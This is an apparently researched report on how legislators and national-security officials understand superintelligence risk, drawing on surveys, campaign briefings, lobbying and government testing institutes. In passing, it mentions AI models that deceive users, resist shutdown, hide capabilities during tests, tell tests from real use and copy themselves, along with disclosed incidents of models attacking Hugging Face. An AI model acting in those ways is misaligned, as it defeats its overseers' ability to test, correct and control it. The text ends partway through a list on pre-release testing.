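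The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) collected survey answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported incidents of their own. In IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said she was sure these events would have influenced the results. The survey predates these disclosures, so practitioners' views in December may be quite different.

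IST defined "AGI-like" systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems (artificial superintelligence) as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median best guess 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |
| When will AGI lead to ASI-like systems? | Median best guess 2038; 20 people said never |
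| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% of respondents said at least 5%, and 26% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said below 1% |

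In the fourth result, the median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI will escape human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. The press release wrongly describes this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. The survey report doesn't include the share who thought a loss of control more likely than not, but that share must be between a quarter and a half, because at least a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 75% or more and no more than half gave one above 33%.

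Other figures were also misstated in public. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects remarks from the launch event. Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the median estimate was 33%. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who had contributed to the survey report, said that 70% thought AI already raised the risk of biological weapons. In fact, 33% thought so, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. Both speakers knew the survey well, yet an aide who relied on the event or the press release would have given a senator the wrong numbers.

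### Whether the estimates were considered ones

The answers on loss of control and on catastrophe are hard to reconcile. A respondent near the middle on both questions might have put the chance of losing control at 33% and the chance of a catastrophe at 4%, which implies that at most one loss of control in eight would kill 10 million people by 2050. That view is defensible if most losses of control would be limited, such as a program that copies itself around the internet and does little harm, but less so if AI would be permanently beyond anyone's control. IST didn't ask respondents to reconcile the two numbers, so the survey doesn't show how many had thought about it.

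The questions about timing were a small, unintended test, because they were among the few where an answer could be plainly wrong. For each event, IST asked for the years by which the respondent saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it happening. Those years have to come in that order, because the chance that something has happened by a given year can't fall over time. About one in six respondents (19 of 111) got the order wrong. Two had simply reversed it, which IST corrected, and the other 17 gave dates in no consistent order. The format may have confused them, since few people outside forecasting use it.

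The most widely quoted result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for American leadership in AI. IST asked how much risk society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of that leadership. In response, 35% said less than 1%, 12% said 20% or more, and about a quarter said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people gave definite answers about both the risk and their limit. The published percentages imply that 25 of them put the risk above their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it below. The 61% combines the first two groups, a total of 34 people, which is fewer than a third of everyone who took part. The nine are ambiguous because respondents chose from ranges. A person who picked "1% to under 5%" for both might think the risk is 2% and accept 4%. The press release opens by attributing the result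 to "a majority of national security experts". One heading in the full report says that most experts place the risk above their limit, but the published percentages imply that only 45% of the 56 did.

Dozens of people with experience in government think that pursuing AI leadership carries about as much risk of mass death as they could accept, or more. A careful person could reasonably decline to name a limit because they think no single number captures the trade-off, so declining isn't a sign of ignorance.

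### Poor understanding or different priorities

Among the practitioners surveyed, 87% agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats to national security. The press release suggests that this may be partly because people who lack technical expertise recognise the capability without seeing its danger.

But the two questions are about different things. A naval officer might know that a model can work out a ship's location from holiday photographs and the crew's running apps, and still worry more about an engineered virus. Each respondent could also choose only three threats. Hostile misuse of AI was in 72% of the top threes, automated disinformation in 51%, and security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI in 39% each. Those four options took up about two-thirds of the available picks, which left little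 room for the rest.

Some respondents may even have welcomed AI's ability to infer hidden facts from scattered data. Intelligence analysis and early warning consist largely of such inference, and 73% of respondents picked them as an area where AI could help national security. Other respondents may have counted an enemy's use of the same technique as hostile misuse.

Different priorities therefore explain the gap at least as well as ignorance does. IST could have separated the two by asking people to rate the harm from each threat on its own scale, or to describe what an enemy could learn about American forces from public data. Someone who agreed that AI can infer secrets but couldn't give an example would probably not have understood the danger. (The press release makes the gap look worse by saying at one point that respondents thought AI could infer "classified" information, when the question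 was about sensitive information.)

In the same ranking, practitioners chose hostile misuse nearly twice as often as the gradual ceding of agency, although their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was one in three. Again, they may have judged misuse to be the more urgent danger. There is some sign that they understood which systems pose a danger of losing control, because only 10% wanted developers to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

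### Missing expertise and reliance on industry

IST also asked an open-ended question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Respondents most often mentioned speed. They described officials who assume they have more time than they do. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

Many other respondents cited a shortage of technical knowledge, including a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". They linked this to dependence on AI companies. If no official can check a claim, the companies selling the technology become the main source of information about it. One respondent described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality", and another feared that companies would use this gap to shape policy for profit. Several said the government had no reliable way of its own to measure what the most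 advanced models can do. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, highlighted this inability to verify the labs' claims as one of the survey's key findings.

In their comments, some respondents said officials overestimated AI. Others said officials expected too much of present systems but underestimated how hard it is to build them into military equipment. A few rejected AGI and superintelligence as ideas to plan around, partly because companies can redefine the terms to attract investment. Those people might look uninformed on a crude quiz, but an official who notices that a company benefits from its own definition of AGI is exercising independent judgement.

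The comments are the best evidence available on independent judgement, and they suggest that it is weak. However, the question assumed a gap to describe, and respondents were mostly judging their colleagues. Specialists in AI policy also have an interest in saying that government needs more specialists. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rarely give the number of people who made each point, so readers can't tell whether "many" means 15 or 60.

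Respondents also had little confidence in the government's ability to respond. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In an optional section, 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, said how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its task in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Another 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. This may well be the best-informed answer, because a system with a tested off switch and narrow permissions is much easier to recover than one without them.

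### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Before IST's survey, the largest studies of American officials' views on AI were of local officials. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 of them about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) later reported surveys of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 about AI's effects and how to regulate it.

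Fifty-two percent of respondents felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI (the paper also gives this figure as 54%). Support for regulation rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, by which time ChatGPT had made AI widely familiar.

The 18-point rise is too large to be a fluke of sampling, since chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 percentage points between two random samples. But Hatz and colleagues recruited a separate sample each year, so part of the change could come from different kinds of people choosing to answer. More support for regulation also doesn't imply more understanding. An official who has just learned that a chatbot can forge a convincing official letter might want rules because she doesn't know what else it can do.

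Local officials will have very little say over superintelligence, so their survey answers are more useful for showing how quickly opinion can change when a technology becomes visible, and how many officials will admit they feel unequipped to deal with it.

### American legislators and their staff

Surveys of American legislators are smaller and less directly about superintelligence risk. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 to ask about their knowledge of AI and their views on it. They received answers from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2%. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole in most respects, though Republicans were slightly overrepresented. Legislators interested in AI may still have been more likely to respond.

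In March 2026, 40 Ohio legislators answered a poll that included six questions on AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of them used AI in their work, 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more, and 3%, presumably one person, thought that people should avoid it. Among the Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, compared with 28% of the Republicans, who leaned towards state regulation. These percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% would be 11 people. Axios reports no questions about severe risks.

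Pollsters in Washington usually survey congressional staff. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules. Punchbowl News, a political newsletter, regularly polls senior aides. Its November 2025 poll had 85 respondents, including chiefs of staff and legislative directors. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), from April, reports that only 11% of respondents thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress.

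That forecast looks sound so far, since no such law had passed by early December, but making it required knowledge of Congress, not of AI. The headline of Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* is about lawmakers, but the poll surveyed their aides. An aide may know more about AI than the member does, or have a different opinion.

Dozens of members of Congress spoke out after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, but none of these polls can show whether they had understood him. Nobody seems to have published a survey of Congress from that autumn, which could have shown, for example, how many of them knew that he didn't consider current models an extinction risk.

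### Britain and the European Union

The most relevant survey of British MPs is a May 2023 YouGov poll of 108 members, commissioned by Appraise, an AI policy network. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* reports that 23% felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about AI. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* adds that 69% had no confidence in existing regulators' ability to govern AI.

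There seems to be no comparable survey of the current House of Commons, about half of whose members were first elected in 2024. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quotes Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, as saying that "most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers". His organisation briefs many politicians, so his impression has some basis, but he also has a reason to emphasise the need for briefings. Awareness is the easiest part of understanding to measure, and a single question in a regular poll of MPs would settle whether he is right.

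The nearest evidence for the European Parliament comes from documents. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CAIS, a German centre for internet research, describes a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer of parliamentary texts from 2020 to 2024. They found that the Parliament's accounts of AI hardly changed, even after the release of ChatGPT. Throughout, the texts expressed a belief that governments can regulate AI effectively and called for coordinated rules. An earlier study, Chiappetta's *Navigating the AI frontier* (2023), used transcripts of committee hearings to examine how members understood bias and discrimination in AI.

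Such studies don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, because the words are already on record. But members choose those words to persuade others, and staff often write them. The stability that Goldmann and Plümer found could mean that the Parliament settled on a sound view early, or that it didn't reconsider when the technology changed. Testing the members would help distinguish these explanations.

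### What nobody has tested

The next table shows which part of understanding each survey comes closest to measuring.

| Survey | Most relevant measure | Part of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, forecasts | Dates and probabilities for AGI, loss of control and catastrophe | Considered estimate |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, comments | Opinions of colleagues' expertise | Independent judgement, indirectly |
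| Hatz and colleagues | Whether officials felt informed enough | Awareness of AI in general |
| Jacobson and colleagues | Legislators' own account of their knowledge | Awareness of AI in general |
| Appraise | Whether MPs felt they understood AI's implications | Awareness of AI in general |
| Ohio and Capitol Hill polls | Use of AI, preferred rules, prospects of a bill | None |

No survey in the table tests whether policymakers understand the argument for superintelligence risk, which is probably the most important thing to understand when a legislature is choosing between a ban, a licensing system and doing nothing. A member who thinks the worry is about robots that hate people could vote for a law that addresses the wrong problem.

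Most of the other measures depend on self-report, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge. When Fox News asked members of Congress to rate their understanding of AI out of ten, Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself about 1.5 and Representative Nancy Mace an eight or nine, according to *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. Mace may know more, or Lummis may just be more aware of how much there is to know. Journalists also tend to report self-assessments as fact. The British poll found that 23% of MPs *felt* they understood AI's implications, but Information Age reported that 23% understood them.

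The selection of respondents probably makes officials look better informed about AI risk than they are. In IST's survey, 85% of respondents deal with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs, which very few officials anywhere do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who care about the subject. The survey therefore can't show how widely knowledge has spread beyond specialists. Only 17% of the respondents with government experience, or about 16 people, had worked in Congress.

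Sponsors can affect survey results without anyone changing an answer. The Future of Life Institute wants governments to treat advanced AI as a grave danger, and its AI and national security lead called the survey "a wake up call for policymakers" in the press release. The institute didn't choose the numbers respondents gave, but a different sponsor might have wanted more questions about, say, the consequences of falling behind China. IST also had views. When it launched the project, before collecting any data, Tkeshelashvili said that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about the risks (*IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*). Given that view, it is natural to interpret an odd pair of answers as a lack of expertise.

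A proper test would not be hard to write. Researchers who take the risk seriously and researchers who don't could agree on a dozen questions with clear answers, such as whether the argument requires an AI to be conscious (it doesn't) or what the 5% in the AI Impacts survey refers to. They could then show each official a short safety claim from a lab and ask what information is missing. Getting politicians to take the test would be much harder. A member of Congress gains nothing by taking it and could be embarrassed if a low score leaked. Staff, who draft most of the bills, might be more willing, especially if the results were anonymous.

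## Where policymakers get their information

Most legislators have no one on staff who can spend much time on AI, so they rely on outsiders to explain superintelligence risk. In Britain, one campaign group, ControlAI, has done much of the explaining. In the US, technology companies spend tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying. Both countries also have neutral advisers, but there are few of them and their work can take months.

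### Many subjects and small offices

An MP might deal with an eviction, a vote on farm subsidies and a question about AI in one afternoon. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, reports that lawmakers' offices have very little spare capacity. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some peers have none.

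Money is only part of the reason. The staffing budget covers about five full-time employees per MP, but most MPs underspend it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority* (2026). Some offices have ten or more people, often part-time, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. Staff complain of unpaid overtime, and a spokesperson quoted in PoliticsHome's *Parliamentary staff overwhelmingly reject pay deal* called their offices "chronically under-resourced". An MP with money left over would probably hire another caseworker before an AI specialist, because constituents with problems such as eviction need help urgently.

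García Martínez, who briefs politicians for ControlAI, estimates that 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot now and then. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Her estimate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and politicians who already knew the subject may have seen no need for one.

Congressional aides have similar trouble. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. But aides are easy to reach. Orpheus and hath report in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that one advocate had 50 to 70 meetings with them in two months of 2023.

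### Science advice inside the legislature

Congress created its own technology advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. The office wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees, and a board of twelve legislators, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. Republicans led by Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995 to shrink the government, when it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

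The nearest replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The team started in 2019 with 49 people and now has more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace the OTA. A new OTA might cost $100 million a year, a tiny share of the federal budget. Congress could fund one at any time, but few members want to argue for more staff because voters tend to think Congress already has too many.

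The Senate AI Working Group held three educational briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, ending with the first classified briefing for all senators devoted to AI. Such briefings can raise awareness quickly, but senators also need someone to ask when they have questions about a bill six months later.

Britain still has its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which serves both houses. *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026), written by POST's head, describes how it works. POST has 13 permanent staff to cover all of science, from obesity to steelmaking, and can produce about 30 major briefings a year. A doctoral student usually does much of the research and drafting during a 13-week placement, interviewing up to 15 experts. Reviewers then check the draft for accuracy and political balance, and POST draws no conclusions of its own.

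Legislators use these briefings. Between January and July 2025, 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library papers cited POST's research. But each briefing takes three to six months. If POST had started one on the day OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, it would have come out between late October and late January, after Alex Sobel presented his bill to ban superintelligence in early September.

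The parliamentary libraries work faster. Before a House of Lords debate on controlling advanced AI in January 2026, the Lords Library published a briefing that would give a peer a good grasp of the argument in about 15 minutes of reading. It explains how people might lose control of advanced AI, says that experts disagree about whether this will ever become a significant risk, and lists proposals from several organisations, including ControlAI.

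### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began briefing UK parliamentarians in September 2024. By February 2026 García Martínez had given more than 140 briefings, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the group's campaign statement. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* later put the number of British supporters at over 125 and reported that the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the US, Canada and Germany.

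The politicians were most surprised to learn that nobody programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being switched off. Developers train a model on huge amounts of data, and such behaviour can emerge without anyone intending it. García Martínez also met people who assumed that a machine must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. One parliamentarian told her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop the project, because "that is what boards are for".

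Early on, staff and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". But about one in three of the first 70 or so politicians it briefed signed. The warnings had some basis, since most of the group didn't sign.

This is a campaigner's account, and it doesn't record what each politician knew before and after a meeting. The totals also don't measure how persuasive the briefings were. A third of 70 is about 23 signatures by May 2025, and at least 75 more came during the next 70 or so briefings. Unless everyone she met in those months signed, some signatories must have decided later, heard the case from one of her colleagues, or signed without any briefing.

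### What a signature shows

García Martínez treats a signature as a sign that a politician understands the issue and cares about it. She writes that parliamentarians are "typically polite and non-confrontational" and rarely tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, so a signature is better evidence than a pleasant meeting. Signing a public statement about extinction could embarrass them, so politeness alone probably explains few of the signatures.

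Party signalling doesn't explain much of the support either. Supporters come from all the main parties, and García Martínez found that party mattered less than whether a politician had studied computing or had worked on problems that need international cooperation, such as climate change. The letter ControlAI published in support of Sobel's bill also had signatories from several parties. Stan notes that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, who have little left to gain from pleasing a party leader.

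Trust is a more likely explanation. García Martínez advises campaigners not to begin by claiming that AI could cause extinction, because the politician will ask how. She begins with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs called reducing extinction risk a global priority, and she watches the politician read the names. This is honest, and deferring to experts is often sensible. But a politician who signs because Geoffrey Hinton did may be unable to explain why Hinton is worried.

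Supporters also do not have to accept much to sign the campaign statement. Its first sentence says, correctly, that scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority. Someone who thinks those scientists are mistaken could still agree that they said it. ControlAI says that lawmakers signed partly because they had received thousands of messages from the public.

A signature is therefore good evidence that a supporter is aware of the risk, but weak evidence that they understand it. ControlAI could test their understanding by asking a sample of supporters, six months after they signed, to explain in their own words how people might lose control of AI.

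### What peers said when they spoke

Speeches are better evidence than signatures because speakers have to give their reasons. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Fairfax opened the debate of 8 January 2026 by thanking ControlAI for its help with his speech. Peers then made several of the arguments that García Martínez recommends as memorable. Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI systems instead of building them piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how such systems work.

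Another debate, about an international moratorium on superintelligence, followed on 29 January. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI, and Lord Clement-Jones used the same 3% remark (Hansard, 2026). Peers often take material from campaigners, and repeating a point doesn't mean they have misunderstood it, but it makes it hard to tell how many of them reached their view independently.

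Some speeches show understanding of the risk. Lord Strasburger accurately explained instrumental convergence, including why a system might resist shutdown. He was less careful with numbers, saying that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That roughly matches the answers to the survey's question about failing to control AI, but the median answer to its general question was 5%.

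Opponents of a moratorium made mistakes as well. Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would take far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide, so North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it undetected. By the autumn Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, which no terrorist group could afford. His worry would make more sense if cheaper methods let small groups copy what the frontier labs have already done.

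Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who is not among the signatories, probably gave the best account of the disagreement. He separated AI that beats humans at one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, from AI that would beat them at everything. He noted that Hinton thinks superintelligence is much closer than many researchers do, and explained why the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks language models will never reach it. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, he concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on requiring companies to submit models for testing.

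ControlAI has briefed members, helped with speeches, published the letter to the prime minister and drafted Sobel's bill. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group is doing similar work in Washington, where it has shared a draft ban with congressional offices of both parties. Industry groups also write bills and hope that members will introduce them. The danger in both cases is that a busy member may never hear the best objection to the text.

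### Company lobbying and election money

Companies have far more money for this work than campaigners do. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying the US government, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them, according to Transformer. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the OTA would cost in today's money. These sums cover all the companies' lobbying, including on subjects such as competition law, so only part went on AI.

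Lobbyists can be well informed. Hammond points out that Nvidia has plenty of people who understand chips, but also a commercial interest in the rules about selling them. An aide who asks Nvidia how a chip works will probably get an accurate answer, but she should be warier of its answer on whether Congress ought to restrict the chip's export.

Lobbying may have changed some minds about superintelligence risk. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) describes two leaders of a House task force on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had said the year before that the most advanced systems left him "freaked out", but now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, said more lawmakers were openly questioning the danger.

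The timing suggests influence but can't prove it. Lieu's question was also one that any legislator should ask before voting for a new law. Neither man became a permanent sceptic. By June 2026 Obernolte had released a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models, which he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

Election spending attracted more publicity. Early reports said that technology companies and investors would contribute up to $200 million to two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, favours faster AI development and a single set of light national rules. It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its biggest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders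 of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Advocates of stricter rules also had super PACs, partly funded by Anthropic. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives CNBC's figures, in millions of dollars, for spending on federal candidates up to 20 October 2026.

| Groups | Primaries | General election | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | 26 | 8 | 34 |
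| Groups favouring stronger safeguards | 32.1 | 6.9 | 39 |

The groups wanting stronger safeguards had spent slightly more. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety law. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost 39% to 35%.

The industry's groups became more cautious once they saw how unpopular AI was with voters. HR NEWS cites Sledge's (2026) late-October analysis of election records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, which found that only 5% of direct spending by the two biggest networks had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed lost, as did their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina.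 But Republicans lost across the country that month, so these losses are weak evidence of how AI money affected the races.

This spending frightens politicians more than it informs them. A legislator who watched the Bores race learned that writing AI safety rules can bring millions of dollars in attack ads, but learned nothing about whether the rules were sensible.

### Fellows and former lab employees

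Some outside experts work temporarily in government. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists with individual members of Congress. Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff who already work in government. Unlike an annual report, a fellow can explain a technical claim on the day a member needs to understand it.

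The dispute is about who funds the fellowships. Transformer reports that some critics say such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Others have complained since 2023 that Horizon depended on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose concern about catastrophic risk might lead Horizon's fellows to neglect present harms. A funder can influence advice by choosing which experts to support, even if it never tells them what to say. Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself.

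Britain has similar arrangements. Meta is paying $1 million to bring AI specialists into government for a year, which Lord Hunt praised in Hansard. The specialists will build software for public services, so they may have no say on superintelligence. Research bodies outside Parliament pay for POST's doctoral students, but POST's staff supervise the students and its reviewers check their work for balance.

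Lab employees who resign have a different kind of authority. When a parliamentarian suggests that company chiefs exaggerate the danger to attract investors, García Martínez answers that some employees have given up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a fair reply, and it may explain why Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 affected Congress so strongly. However, those who resign in protest are likely to be the most worried. They can say what happened inside a lab, such as whether managers shortened a safety test, but they have no special knowledge of whether superintelligence will kill everyone.

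Mondaq describes an open letter that Darren Jones, a British Labour MP, wrote after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly warned of extinction. Jones argued that governments must step in whether or not such warnings are genuine. That is a reasonable case for investigating the warnings, but lawmakers need some view of how likely they are to be true before choosing a particular law.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

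Two international bodies try to give governments a neutral account of the evidence. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which the countries that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park commissioned. Yoshua Bengio leads its more than 100 experts, who review existing research. Governments and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in and do not recommend policies.

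The 2025 edition distinguishes two ways of losing control, which the House of Lords Library explains for peers. In the passive kind, people stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complicated, or because they trust it too much. In the active kind, the AI undermines human control, for example by hiding what it can do during a test. The 2026 edition, published in February, says systems at the time couldn't cause such a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. It also warns that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

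The Lords Library's briefing is the clearest evidence that the *International AI Safety Report* reaches legislators. Ten of the 18 references in the briefing's explanation of the risk cite the report's 2025 edition. Yet none of the first eight speakers in the debate the briefing was written for mentioned the report, and nobody seems to have mentioned it in the debate three weeks later. Peers quoted Hinton, Amodei and the head of MI5 instead. Some may have learned the argument from the briefing and then looked for a more quotable authority.

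Lord Hunt cited the 2026 edition within weeks of its release in his article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He mentions its scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but he doesn't add in that passage that experts disagree about how likely these are. He had called for a moratorium before that edition came out, so he was using it to support a view he already held. Bennett explains that researchers who study legislatures call this symbolic use of evidence and distinguish it from using evidence to make a decision.

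The prime minister provided a better example, although his source was a British government body. In November 2026 Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He included the institute's uncertainty, which politicians often leave out when they quote experts.

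The UN has a newer panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. They write an annual summary of the research for governments to discuss, again without recommending policies. In the Lords debate of 29 January, a British minister said the UK had helped create the panel. It had not yet written a report by then, and there is little sign so far that legislators use its work.

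Omaar warned the Senate in 2023 that a panel of this kind could produce a "brittle consensus" because research on AI safety was too thin to support a firm one. Omaar also warned that politicians might fight over the panel's findings. The *International AI Safety Report* partly avoids these problems by describing disagreements instead of settling them. That makes it more trustworthy, but a legislator with ten minutes to prepare may find a campaigner's list of famous names easier to use.

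## The public bodies that test and oversee advanced AI

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before companies release them, but it can't force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The EU AI Office can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has struggled to hire enough experts. The American testing centre is small and has no powers of its own. In June 2026, the US government made a company withdraw two models by using export controls, which are meant for a different purpose.

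### Budgets and staff

| Body | Budget | Staff | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Before release, if the company agrees | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $11 million a year | A few dozen at most, judging by its budget | Before release, if the company agrees | None of its own |
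| EU AI Office | €46.5 million (2025 figure) | More than 125 of all kinds (2025 figure) | Can demand access since August 2026 | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Not given | About 30 planned at its launch in 2024 | No right of access | None, though a ministry can fine developers |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute, which also has over £15 million for grants to other researchers and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The £100 million it began with in 2023 was a starting sum rather than an annual budget, so the present £66 million a year is not a cut.

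CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its budget of $11 million is about an eighth of the British institute's. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for fewer than 40 and leave nothing for computing. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes part of a government loan. It estimates that even a minimal version of CAISI, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to make the centre permanent in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

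The Trump administration has asked Congress for $28 million to fund CAISI in 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*), while proposing to cut NIST as a whole by 28%, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. CAISI's planned work includes testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying Chinese models and assessing the state of AI progress. Loss of control isn't on the list, although the assessment of progress might cover it. The British institute, by contrast, researches alignment, ways to control misaligned systems, and whether models can copy themselves or evade control.

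Governments spend far more on using AI than on testing it. In the Brookings Institution study *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. These contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion, or nearly 99%. The health department accounts for $138 million and NASA for $45 million.

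Comparing the defence total with CAISI's annual budget gives a misleading ratio of more than 8,000 to one, because the $90.7 billion is the most the department could spend over many years. Most of that potential value lies in contracts that price each order separately. Agencies had committed only $7.2 billion under all the contracts, or about $2.9 billion a year, which is roughly 260 times CAISI's budget. Even this may be too high, because the search counted the full value of contracts in which AI was only a small part. Testing also may not need nearly as much money as buying, since one evaluation of a model can inform every agency that uses it.

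Britain's main public research funder plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years, according to the UK government. In an average year, that is about six times the AI Security Institute's budget. The two ratios don't show which country takes safety more seriously, because the British figure covers research while the American one covers contracts, mostly military.

### How a government tests a model before release

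Details vary between institutes and companies, and much of the work is confidential, but a test usually goes roughly like this:

1. The company tells the institute that a model is nearly ready, and they agree on dates, subjects and confidentiality.
2. The company gives the testers access to a late version, which normally keeps running on the company's own computers. The testers send it tasks and read what it does.
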